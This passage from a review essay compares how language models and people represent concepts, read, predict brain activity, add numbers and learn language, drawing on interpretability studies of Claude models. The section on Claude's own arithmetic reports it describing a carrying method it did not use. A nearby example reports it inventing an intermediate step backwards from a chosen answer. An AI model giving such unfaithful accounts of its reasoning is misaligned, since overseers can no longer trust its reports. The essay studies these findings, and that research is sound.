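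The model did worst on the odd-one-out choices that depended on colour or texture. Xu and colleagues compare this with people blind from birth, who learn about colours mostly by inference and whose knowledge of them differs markedly from that of sighted people. The comparison suggests that the gap comes from missing information more than from a different strategy. The matches between the model and people could likewise come from shared information alone. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that LLMs may not use these representations when they produce ordinary text.

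Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, reach a much less favourable conclusion. They tested more than 40 models on 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments. None was a leading closed model, because the researchers needed access to the vectors. They used the k-means algorithm to sort each model's vectors into groups of close neighbours. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, these groups typically scored about 0.55 against the human categories at the models' best layers. Word2Vec and GloVe, which date from 2013 and 2014 and give each word a fixed vector, did about as well as modern LLMs. A model can therefore match human categories this well using little more than information about which words occur near each other.

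The models did worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether the vector for "robin" was closer to the vector for "bird" than the one for "penguin" was. For most LLMs that generate text, the correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.15 when the vectors came from the input layer, before the network had processed them. The inner layers that sorted items best into categories did even worse on typicality.

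These results may not contradict those of Xu and colleagues, who gave the network a whole definition to process. Xu and colleagues also tested finer distinctions, such as how fast or how large various animals are, and found correlations above 0.5 with human ratings on 48 of 52 scales. A model may encode a lot of information about penguins without placing "penguin" at a human-like distance from "bird".

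Shani and colleagues' most striking claim is that LLMs compress concepts more aggressively than people do. They score a set of categories as follows, with lower scores counting as more efficient:

score = bits of information the category gives about an item + average squared distance from the category's centre

The models' groups scored lower than the human categories throughout. Shani and colleagues conclude that LLMs favour statistical efficiency, while people keep richer categories that help them reason flexibly.

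However, the method favours the models' groups. Suppose a model places five animals along a line, with robin at 1, sparrow at 2, bat at 3, mouse at 7 and dog at 8. People group the bat with the mouse and the dog, but k-means groups it with the birds because that reduces the spread within groups. Both sortings have one group of two and one of three, so the first part of the score is 0.97 bits for each. The average squared distance is 2.9 for the human categories and 0.5 for the k-means groups, which gives total scores of about 3.9 and 1.5, where lower is better. The k-means groups score better because the algorithm minimises the same distances that the score counts, in the model's own vectors. The result shows that people's categories don't follow the model's distances exactly, but it is weak evidence that people and models optimise for different things.

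### Surprisal and reading times

The second method uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word. With logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Researchers record how long people take to read each word of a text, run the same text through a model, and fit an equation such as this:

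reading time = *a* + *b* × word length + *c* × word frequency + *d* × surprisal

They usually include the two previous words as well, because a difficult word can also slow people down on the words after it. They then remove the current word's surprisal and see how much worse the equation fits.

A good fit suggests that readers find the words unexpected that the model gives a low probability. But surprisal is a single number per word, and a table of word pairs, a program that applies grammar rules and a transformer could all produce the same number. Kuribayashi and colleagues therefore place the theory that surprisal causes reading difficulty at Marr's computational level. Comparing surprisal with reading difficulty can't, on its own, show that models and people use the same strategy.

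Surprisal doesn't fully explain how people read garden-path sentences. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most readers take "raced" as the main verb until they reach "fell". A model also finds "fell" improbable, so surprisal correctly predicts some delay. If each bit added 4 milliseconds and "fell" had a surprisal of 12 bits (both numbers are invented), the predicted delay would be 48 milliseconds. But a reader who has to go back and work out that someone raced the horse may need much longer. Kuribayashi and colleagues cite several critics who argue that surprisal doesn't account for the effort complex sentences require. People may have a repair process that next-word probabilities don't capture.

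People read the wrong verb "were" faster in "The problem in the classrooms were solved" than in "The problem in the classroom were solved". Soo Hyun Ryu and Richard Lewis reported in 2021 that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, likewise gave the wrong verb a higher probability when a nearby noun agreed with it. Writers make this agreement error too, so the model could have learned from text that "were" is fairly likely in such sentences.

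Ryu and Lewis used entropy to measure how widely the model spread its attention over the nouns. The entropy is 0 bits if all the attention goes to "problem" and 1 bit if "problem" and "classrooms" each get half. It was higher when the sentence contained a similar noun, as theories of human memory retrieval predict. This is better evidence of a shared strategy than the reading times, because no text records how a reader's memory search is divided between two nouns. The evidence would be even stronger if changing the attention pattern changed the model's choice of verb as the theories predict.

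### Why larger models seemed to read less like people

For years, language models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted reading times better. In 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported that this trend had reversed. Part of the reason is that large models predict rare words much better than human readers do. A model trained on thousands of articles about kidneys may give a high probability to "glomerulus", a word that makes most readers pause.

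Kuribayashi and colleagues largely removed this disadvantage by taking predictions from the inner layers of 21 models with a technique called the logit lens. It converts a token's running representation at an inner layer into word probabilities, as if the network ended there. Luck is unlikely to be the main explanation for the result, even though a larger network has more layers and so more chances of a lucky match. In many of the larger models, about 80% of the inner layers beat the best score of any final layer in the same family.

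The best-fitting layer depended on what the researchers measured. On one set of stories, layers in the second fifth of the network improved predictions of ordinary reading times more than three times as much as layers in the last fifth. When people had to choose between two next words, which takes longer and requires more use of context, the last fifth improved predictions almost twenty times as much as the first. On this task with the same stories, larger models still did worse than smaller ones, even at their best layers. A test in 13 languages also gave mixed results.

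Early layers parallel quick human responses, and later layers parallel slower ones, but an early layer can match people's first glances for a different reason. Kuribayashi and colleagues also found that the predictions of early layers resemble those of a table that uses only the previous word. People may rely on so little context because their memory is limited, while an early layer does so because the network has only begun to combine the words.

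### Predicting brain activity

The third method uses regression to predict brain activity from a model's internal states. People read or listen to a text, often in a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner, which detects changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. The researchers give the same text to an LLM, record its activations, and find the weights that best predict each voxel:

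predicted response = *w*₁ × activation₁ + *w*₂ × activation₂ + …

Researchers then test the equation on recordings they did not use to find the weights. A high score shows that the activations contain information about something the voxel responds to. Because the regression can use thousands of activations, that something may be the meaning of a sentence or only its length.

A 2021 study by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues made this method famous in LLM research. They tested 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. GPT-2 XL, with about 1.5 billion weights, did best, and on one set it accounted for 100% of the "explainable" variation. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain, like the model, may be optimised to predict the next word.

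The word "explainable" matters because brain recordings are noisy. Researchers estimate the highest score any model could achieve, called the noise ceiling, and divide the model's score by it. If the ceiling is a correlation of 0.2, a model that reaches 0.2 scores 100%, although it accounts for only 4% of the variation (0.2²). The correction is reasonable if the ceiling is right, but it makes a small raw score look large, and a ceiling that is too low inflates the result. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models*, found that one network scored at least 100% when they applied Schrimpf and colleagues' ceiling. The network probably hadn't captured everything predictable about the brain, so the ceiling was probably too low.

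### What simple features can explain

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain*, reanalysed all three sets of recordings. They focused on the one in which people read short passages and the scanner took one image per sentence. Earlier studies had set aside random sentences for testing, so the regression had often been trained on the brain's responses to the sentences just before and after each test sentence. Brain signals change slowly, which makes neighbouring responses similar whatever the sentences mean.

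To show how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that used only which sentences came from the same passage and how close together they were, with no information about language. It outperformed GPT-2 XL in both experiments in this set, and could account for 82% of what GPT-2 XL explained in one and 63% in the other. When they tested on whole passages that had not been used to fit the regression, GPT-2 XL explained only about 3% of the raw variation.

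They also examined a puzzling 2021 finding that networks with random weights predicted brain activity well. This had suggested that the transformer's design is brain-like, which would support the third premise of the Occam's razor argument. But the length of each sentence and its position in the passage accounted for at least 98% of what an untrained GPT-2 XL explained. Even a random network carries this information. Its vectors tend to have a small positive average, so their sum is larger for longer sentences. GPT-2 also adds a position code to each token, so sentences in the same position get similar vectors.

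Training added some real information about language, but most of it was simple. These are the shares of the trained GPT-2 XL's predictions that Feghhi and colleagues could account for as they added features:

| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Plus a fixed vector for each word | 81% | 90% |
| Plus the sense of each word in context | 86% | 93% |
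| Plus sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

In a second set of recordings, from electrodes on the brain, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82% of what the trained network explained. In the third set, the network did no better than chance. Feghhi and colleagues caution that datasets with much more data per person might show a larger advantage for LLMs.

Hadidi, Feghhi and Song later studied more models and recordings in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, and again found that position and the rate at which words arrive fully explained the success of untrained networks. These features were also competitive with trained LLMs. Many other studies, however, had avoided the problems the paper describes. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) applied strict controls to 432 results, and only 67 passed.

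The remaining fit may be real. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* found that correlations between LLMs and brains survived when researchers reduced the number of dimensions, and that they were specific to models trained on human language. Readers also have to process word meanings. But two systems can both represent what "coffee" means and use that information differently.

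### Whether larger models fit the brain better

If LLMs become more like people as they improve, larger ones should predict brain activity better. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes studies in which the fit improved steadily as model size multiplied. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found that the improvement soon stops, with 3-billion-weight models doing clearly better than 1-billion-weight models but no worse than those with 7 to 14 billion.

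A larger model also has longer vectors, which give the regression more numbers to work with. Lin and colleagues controlled for this by comparing each trained network with an untrained one of the same size. The untrained networks also predicted reading times and brain activity better as they grew, because even random connections combine the current word with earlier ones, giving the regression many different mixtures of the recent text. The trained networks' advantage shrank significantly as size increased in 14 of 20 comparisons. On three of the five datasets, it fell to zero at a few billion weights.

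Lin and colleagues think this may mean that larger LLMs are increasingly unlike human readers. That is possible, but a trained and an untrained network could also get equal scores by predicting different parts of the signal, for example if one captured a sentence's meaning and the other its length. The results do show that a larger model's higher score is poor evidence of a more human-like strategy unless researchers control for vector size.

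### Language and reasoning in the brain

Most of this research concerns the language network, a set of areas mainly in the left half of the brain that respond to speech and writing. People rely on other areas for much of their reasoning. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) describes a separate "multiple-demand" network that is active during mathematics and unfamiliar problems. It also cites evidence that people who have lost much of their language through brain damage can still reason logically. An LLM could therefore match the language network closely without reasoning as people do.

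The fit in the language network seems to depend mainly on grammar and other rules of language. AlKhamissi (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, concludes that a model's knowledge of these rules matches the network more closely than its ability to use language for reasoning does. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) followed one model through training. After 5 to 13 billion tokens, the model began to write well-formed prose, and a gap appeared between how well it predicted activity in the left and right halves of the brain. Its scores on school mathematics and common-sense questions did not follow the same pattern.

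LLMs can also predict brain activity outside the language network. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) used either a prompt instruction or further training to make six specialised versions of a model, one each for the senses, space, numbers, reasoning, other people and abstract ideas. They then tested whether, for example, the numbers version was the best at predicting activity in brain areas that other studies associate with numbers.

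The matching version ranked above chance on average in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and the result was statistically significant in 12. Instructions to become an expert in something irrelevant, such as restoring vintage typewriters, did not have the same effect. However, the people in the scanner were listening to stories or reading, not solving problems. If a story mentions prices, a model focused on numbers will represent them more strongly, and a brain area that handles numbers may respond to them. The two would then match because both represent the story's content, which wouldn't show that the model calculates as people do.

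Intervention experiments can do more than measure a correlation. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) describes one in which an LLM helped researchers choose sentences to increase or suppress activity in the language network. The sentences had the intended effect in people the researchers had not scanned before, so the predictions did not just reflect chance features of the original recordings. But the effect depended mainly on how surprising and well-formed the sentences were, and different procedures could detect both properties.

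Researchers can also change the model. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well. Those models did worse on language tests, especially tests of grammar and meaning. The paper concludes that similarity to the brain is necessary for good language ability. A simpler explanation is that the training removed information about grammar and meaning that any system needs to handle language well, however it uses that information.

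*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* reports the most relevant result for reasoning. It identifies directions in LLMs' activations that are shared with brain recordings of people performing tasks. Across ten models, pushing activations in these directions while the model worked raised accuracy on reasoning problems by up to 13 percentage points. This suggests that some of what LLMs and brains share matters for reasoning. But a shared direction might represent something as general as a problem's difficulty, which would help a model reason better even if its next step were nothing like a person's.

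## The strategies found inside language models

To learn which strategy a model uses, researchers have to identify the steps inside it and show that its output depends on them. This can distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same answers. Neel Nanda and colleagues used this approach to discover that their small transformer did modular addition by rotation. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has since looked for strategies inside much larger models.

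### How a causal test works

Suppose Carla and Dev both know that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Carla works it out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, while Dev has memorised the sentence. If we could replace any thought of Texas in their heads with the thought of California, Carla would answer "Sacramento", but Dev would still answer "Austin" because he never thought about Texas.

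Nobody can do this to a person, but Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They first had to find the model's equivalent of a thought about Texas. Single units are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the network's feed-forward layers, made of 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. They labelled each feature by looking at the texts that activated it, then traced how features strengthened or weakened one another on the way to a particular answer.

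Such a trace describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, the researchers suppressed or strengthened the relevant features in the original model and checked whether the output changed as the trace predicted.

The method misses a lot. The substitute does not reproduce the original exactly, and nobody can interpret the part it leaves out. It also copies the original's attention patterns without explaining why attention goes where it does. Lindsey and colleagues say they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Their examples therefore show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can use these strategies, but not how often it does.

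### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

When Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" more likely. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas ones, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promoted naming a capital made it produce words that were not capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento", as Carla would.

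Like Dev, Claude also linked "Dallas" directly to "Austin", without going through Texas. In the trace, this direct route and the route through Texas both raised the score for "Austin" in the same pass through the network. Someone who grew up in Texas might also have both routes, though psychologists can't easily tell whether both contribute to any one answer.

The test rules out the idea that Claude only memorised this sentence. It is weaker evidence that Claude thinks specifically like a person, because answering the question more or less requires the two steps. A database that stores cities in one table and capitals in another would also need both steps.

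### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the second was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. They had expected Claude to improvise that line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

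These features controlled what came next. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted either "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and Claude ended the line with it 70% of the time. Claude also wrote the rest of the line to fit the inserted word. After a first line about moonlight, inserting "green" produced a line about a meadow. In the carrot poem, changing the features had an effect only at the line break, so Claude chose the ending there.

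Many people who write verse also think of a rhyme first and work towards it, perhaps with a second one in mind. But unlike them, Claude can't cross out a line that doesn't work and has to continue from the words it has already produced. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may have improvised the other poems, or the researchers' tools may have missed the plan.

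Language models probably did not learn this planning by simple copying, because a finished poem does not record the order in which the poet thought of the words. But any system that produces rhymes one word at a time will do better if it chooses the ending early. The planning is a good example of convergence caused by the demands of a task, and it supports the view that next-word prediction can produce strategies that people also use.

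### Adding 36 and 59

At school, most people learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Claude 3.5 Haiku, when it had to answer at once, used two paths in parallel:

- One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other path worked out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5.

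The answer has to satisfy both. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so Claude answered 95.

The second path includes a step that people also use, since Claude has in effect memorised the table of one-digit sums. The estimate also somewhat resembles what people do, because they often round 59 to 60. But someone who rounds usually adds 36 and 60 exactly and then subtracts 1, whereas Claude's estimate stays vague and is corrected by the last digit. Claude never carries a ten, because the estimate already includes it.

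The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in texts that contain no explicit sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 1959 to the journal's volume number gives the year of publication, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, and Claude used the feature to predict that year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", Claude predicted 1998. So Claude had learned a piece of arithmetic that it could reuse without being asked for a sum. People also reuse arithmetic, though few would work out the date of a citation this way.

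Other models also seem to do arithmetic without a single procedure. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported that Llama 3 8B and several other LLMs rely on a "bag of heuristics". They found units that each detect a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raise the scores of the answers that fit it. No single unit computes the sum, but the correct answer gets the highest score because many units add to it at once.

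These partial rules are quite unlike carrying, but the comparison may be unfair. Carrying is a sequence of steps that a person can notice, while the partial rules explain how a model gets an answer in one go. The human equivalent is the process that makes "15" come to mind when we see 6 + 9. Nobody knows in comparable detail how nerve cells do that, and they might also combine many partial clues. The two-path method therefore differs more clearly from the school method than a model's units do from a brain's cells.

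### What Claude says about its own arithmetic

After Claude answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer in this conversation too, and found the same two paths as before rather than the school method Claude had described.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to add from training on sums, and separately learned to explain addition from training on people's explanations. The explanation, at least, seems to come from imitating people.

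People also misreport their own reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases explain themselves with general beliefs about why people choose things, which is why onlookers tend to offer the same explanations. Claude's account of how it added fits this description well, because anyone who had been to school could have given it without seeing Claude do the sum.

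However, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of replies to a later Anthropic study, that people can introspect on slow, step-by-step thinking but often invent explanations for other processes. Someone who has just carried a 1 can usually tell you so, but could say very little about how they knew that 6 and 9 make 15. Since Claude produced 95 in one go, its false report is closer to the second case.

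The steps a model writes out can also be misleading. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, Claude had a target answer and worked backwards from it to invent an intermediate value that would lead there, as a pupil might after seeing the answers at the back of the book. A commenter on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of this research, compared this with the rhyming couplet, since in both cases Claude chooses the ending first and then works out how to reach it.

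### Fast and slow thinking

Psychologists often distinguish fast thinking, which is automatic and comes from long practice, from slow thinking, which takes effort and can deal with unfamiliar problems. Daniel Kahneman made the distinction famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In Sripada's examples, seeing a photograph of John Travolta brings his name to mind without any reasoning, but multiplying two large numbers in your head takes a series of steps.

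On Mindscape, Sripada matched fast thinking with knowledge stored in an LLM's weights, such as the fact that a dropped vase will shatter. He matched slow thinking with chain of thought and in-context learning, which he often calls in-context processing. He described stored knowledge and in-context processing as the ends of a continuum, because everything an LLM does requires both weights and activations. At one end, the weights lead almost directly from the prompt to the answer, while at the other the model first has to build a lot of temporary structure in its activations.

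Chain of thought matches slow thinking better than in-context processing does. It takes longer, proceeds in steps and helps with hard problems. In-context processing is flexible, but it isn't slow. When a model infers from two examples that it should give Marie Curie's nationality, it does so in a single pass, through as many layers as it would use to recall that she discovered radium. A person might well see that pattern at a glance too, and psychologists would call that fast thinking.

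Sripada admits that the theory of fast and slow thinking in humans is often little more than two lists of adjectives. He sees this as a reason to study LLMs, because researchers can examine how stored and in-context processing work. That could be very useful, but if slow thinking isn't precisely defined, it is too easy to show that an LLM has it. Satellite navigation also combines stored maps with new traffic information, but few people would conclude that it has both kinds of thinking.

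### The crayon experiment

Sripada's laboratory tried to make the comparison more exact with a version of the Stroop task. The researchers used Gemma 2B, a small Google model trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. They told it that a crayon was red and asked it to complete "so you say the crayon is". The practised answer was "red". They then added a rule at the start of the prompt that reversed the colours, making "blue" the correct answer.

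According to Sripada, one set of causal pathways in the model carried the habit, and another carried the rule and opposed the first. The model did worse when habit and rule conflicted, as people do, and better when they agreed. Further training on the habit strengthened its effects. Making the rule very long weakened its effect on the model, which hurt performance only when there was a conflict. The experiment appears to be unpublished, and neither Sripada's description nor a short University of Michigan article about his research on fast and slow thinking gives any figures.

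If the results hold up, most of them would follow from any system that adds up two influences. Suppose that habit adds 3 points to "red" and the rule adds 4 points to whichever colour it calls for. These numbers are invented:

| | Habit and rule agree on "red" | Rule calls for "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rule | "red" wins by 7 | "blue" wins by 1 |
| Long rule, worth only 2 points | "red" wins by 5 | "red" wins by 1 |

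The long rule causes errors only in the second column, as Sripada reports. Raising the habit from 3 points to 5 would do the same. The pattern therefore doesn't require anything specific to people. But one of the best-known models of the human Stroop effect, which Jonathan Cohen, Kevin Dunbar and James McClelland published in 1990, also has two pathways of unequal strength that compete for the response. If that model is right, people and Gemma may share a strategy here, though a very simple one.

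Sripada also reports that Gemma, like people, handles a conflict better if the previous trial contained one too. Adding points does not explain this effect. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the effect in people as a clue to how they call on a limited supply of mental control. But if the previous trial was still in Gemma's prompt, it may have served as an in-context example of following the rule instead of the habit. Researchers could check whether the effect remains when the previous trial used a different rule.

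Models and people can also differ on tasks that call for the same kind of control. *CogBattery* includes one in which participants respond to most signals but must hold back for some. People responded on 21.4% of the trials where they should have held back, while the nine models with at least 27 billion weights never did. People probably make many of these errors because they are in a hurry, and presenting the task in text removed the time pressure.

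### A workspace in the middle layers

If LLMs have something like slow thinking, we should be able to find the internal states it uses. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a candidate for these states in several Claude models, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They took the idea from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. In this theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that mostly work separately. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all of them can use it and where we can talk about it and reason with it. Most of what the brain does, such as keeping us upright, never enters the workspace.

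Gurnee and colleagues began by looking for states that dispose a model to say a particular word, whether or not it actually says it. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the running representation would affect the final one, at that token and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. This gave them a table of numbers, *J*, for each layer:

final vector ≈ *J* × inner vector

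The network's usual last step then turns the final vector into scores for words. The logit lens, which Kuribayashi and colleagues used, skips *J*. Averaging picks out states that would make the model say "spider" in many contexts, rather than states that led to it only once by chance. Gurnee and colleagues call the space of these states the J-space, which accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

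They then tested whether the model uses these states to reason. To complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model has to identify a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. "Spider" showed up in the middle layers, and when the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These results are much broader evidence of multi-step recall than the Dallas example, although many of the swaps failed.

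Swapping the animal worked at earlier layers than swapping the number did, which suggests that the animal comes first and the number follows from it. This is evidence against the possibility that the vector for "spider" might already contain some of the answer, so that swapping it simply inserts a 6. Longer calculations also happened in order. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, 21 came to the top first, then 42, then 49.

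In the most informative experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish. The word "Spanish" was readable in the J-space whatever the model had to do with the passage. When the researchers swapped it for "French", the model said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the same language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Correlations with brain recordings could miss this difference between tasks that depended on the information in the J-space and tasks where it was merely present.

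Removing the ten strongest J-space states at each token had a similarly uneven effect. Sonnet 4.5 could still judge whether sentences were grammatical and whether a text was positive or negative, but removing the states across a wide range of layers brought its accuracy on two-step questions close to zero. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its steps, because, like a person with pencil and paper, it no longer had to keep track of everything internally.

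Without the J-space, the model did almost as well on multiple-choice questions about facts, but much worse on trivia questions for which it had to produce the answer itself. It also did worse at translation. Anthropic's summary nonetheless lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't need the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that what is automatic for a model only partly matches what is automatic for a person.

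### Replies from neuroscientists and other researchers

Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the modern version of global workspace theory, were enthusiastic and particularly struck that the J-space emerged in training, although nobody had designed it or rewarded it directly. This makes it better evidence of convergence than the transformer's resemblance to production systems, because engineers built in that resemblance. But the designers also supplied part of what a shared workspace needs, since the residual stream gives every layer access to the same information.

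Dehaene and Naccache also listed differences. In the brain, loops of activity keep information in the workspace, and a transformer has no such loops within a single pass. The J-space also seemed too large, with about 25 word-states active at a time, while most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. Gurnee and colleagues found that many of these words are related, as "whale" and "ocean" are. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were present in the J-space at any point, which is closer to the human figure but still higher.

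Dehaene and Naccache had asked for two further tests. In people, a faint stimulus tends either to reach awareness fully or not at all. To test for a similar effect, Gurnee and colleagues fed the model a blend of two country names. The early layers changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend, but from about two-fifths of the way through the network, the activations jumped to one country or the other. In the second test, the model read a text about croissants and the Louvre, which implied France, and had to name a different country. Removing "France" from the early part of the workspace made the model about five times as likely to fail, but hardly affected its ability to name France when asked to. So the model needs this representation of France to hold back the obvious answer. This is better evidence of something like human control than Sripada's crayon results, because adding up two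 influences would not by itself predict it.

In their reply, Patrick Butlin and colleagues call the research an important step but are unsure about parts of the case for a workspace. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, reproduced some of the findings on a model whose weights are public. In its explainer *J-Space*, Hugging Face also tries to reproduce a small example on an open model. These replications matter more than the praise, since Anthropic was studying its own models and chose the commentators, and Dehaene and Naccache have reason to welcome support for their theory.

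Even if the J-space is a workspace, a model could share information internally the way a person does and still use different strategies. Ann and Ben presumably both have a workspace in this sense, but they add up the numbers from 1 to 100 in different ways. The finding therefore supports similar organisation more than a shared strategy on any particular task. It also depends on a disputed theory of the human brain. If neuroscientists abandon that theory, the J-space will no longer be evidence that Claude resembles people, though the finding about Claude itself will still hold.

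### Testing people with what the models reveal

We now know more about how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 than about how any particular person does. Psychologists rely partly on what people say about their methods, and Nisbett and Wilson showed how unreliable those reports can be. We believe that poets choose their rhymes in advance largely because poets tell us so. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one thought for another inside a language model, which Dehaene and Naccache say neuroscientists wish they could do but still can't.

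But researchers can use a strategy found inside a model to predict behaviour, and then test those predictions on people. If Claude's rough estimate for 36 + 59 were a little too low, say 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85. If it were too high, say 101, the answer would be 105. The two-path method should therefore produce errors of exactly ten in either direction, even on sums with no carrying, such as 32 + 41. Someone who uses the school method and forgets to carry would also answer 85, but would rarely answer 105, and could not make this mistake on 32 + 41. Researchers could give a few hundred such sums to people under time pressure, and to models without room to write out their steps, to see how many people add as Claude does.

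## How models and children learn

LLMs need far more language than children do to become fluent. On Mindscape, Sripada called this "an embarrassment for my position". He estimated that a child might need 100 million tokens and an LLM 100 to 300 billion, or 1,000 to 3,000 times as many. A learner that needs so much more data may draw different conclusions from it and so end up with different strategies.

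### How many words a child hears

Sripada's estimate of LLM training data is too low for current models. His upper figure is about what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, whereas developers now typically use trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). The paper also cites evidence that children have heard about 50 million words by the age of five, when they process grammar much as adults do. That is an average of 10 million words a year, or about 27,000 a day. The table assumes that this rate stays constant and that a model learns from only one trillion words.

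| Child's age | Words heard | Model's words for each word the child has heard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 100,000 |
| 5 | 50 million | 20,000 |
| 10 | 100 million | 10,000 |

A model trained on ten trillion words would receive 200,000 times as many words as a child does by age five. Tokens are often shorter than words, but this affects the comparison much less than the size of the training set does.

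These ratios exaggerate how much text a model needs to learn language alone, because the same text also teaches it chemistry, law and programming. They also leave out most of a child's experience. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) acknowledge in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that models get more words than children but much less rich input. A child may hear "cup" as someone hands her one, then later ask for a cup and see whether she gets one. If she says "goed", a parent may reply with "went". But sight can't explain the whole gap, since children blind from birth also learn to speak fluently.

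A child starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while a model starts with random weights. A child may therefore be born with some of what a model has to learn from text. Linguists disagree about how much of what children inherit is specific to language.

### Training models on a child's share of words

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, tests how well models can learn from less text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese. The main tracks allow at most 10 million or 100 million words, about what a child would hear in one year and ten years, respectively. They let a model go through the text ten times and set no limit on computation (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026). A model with 100 million words can therefore process a billion, whereas a child hears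 most sentences only once.

The most common test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Individual people score about 90%, and their combined judgements score 96%. GPT-BERT, from 2024, did best among the models that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, which included winners from 2025. It scored 81% when trained on 10 million words and 86% when trained on 100 million, so ten times as much text removed only about a quarter of its errors.

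GPT-BERT learns partly by filling gaps in sentences, using the words on both sides. GPT-2 uses only earlier words, as a listener has to, and it scored 75% after training on 100 million words.

Models do worse on constructions that children seldom hear. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, we move the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who moved the first one would ask, "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Models trained on 9.6 million words of conversations with children failed to follow the main-clause rule. In a 2026 study, GPT-2 formed questions hardly better than chance, whether it was trained on 10 million words or 50 million.

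Changing the training target may help models learn the correct rule. Futrell and Mahowald cite a study in which networks learned it from the same data when given a more realistic target. That study did not use child-like text, however, so it doesn't show that a model could learn the rule from what children hear. Bazin and colleagues conclude that LLMs have not shown that people can learn grammar without inborn knowledge specific to language, but that the models' failures don't show that such knowledge is necessary.

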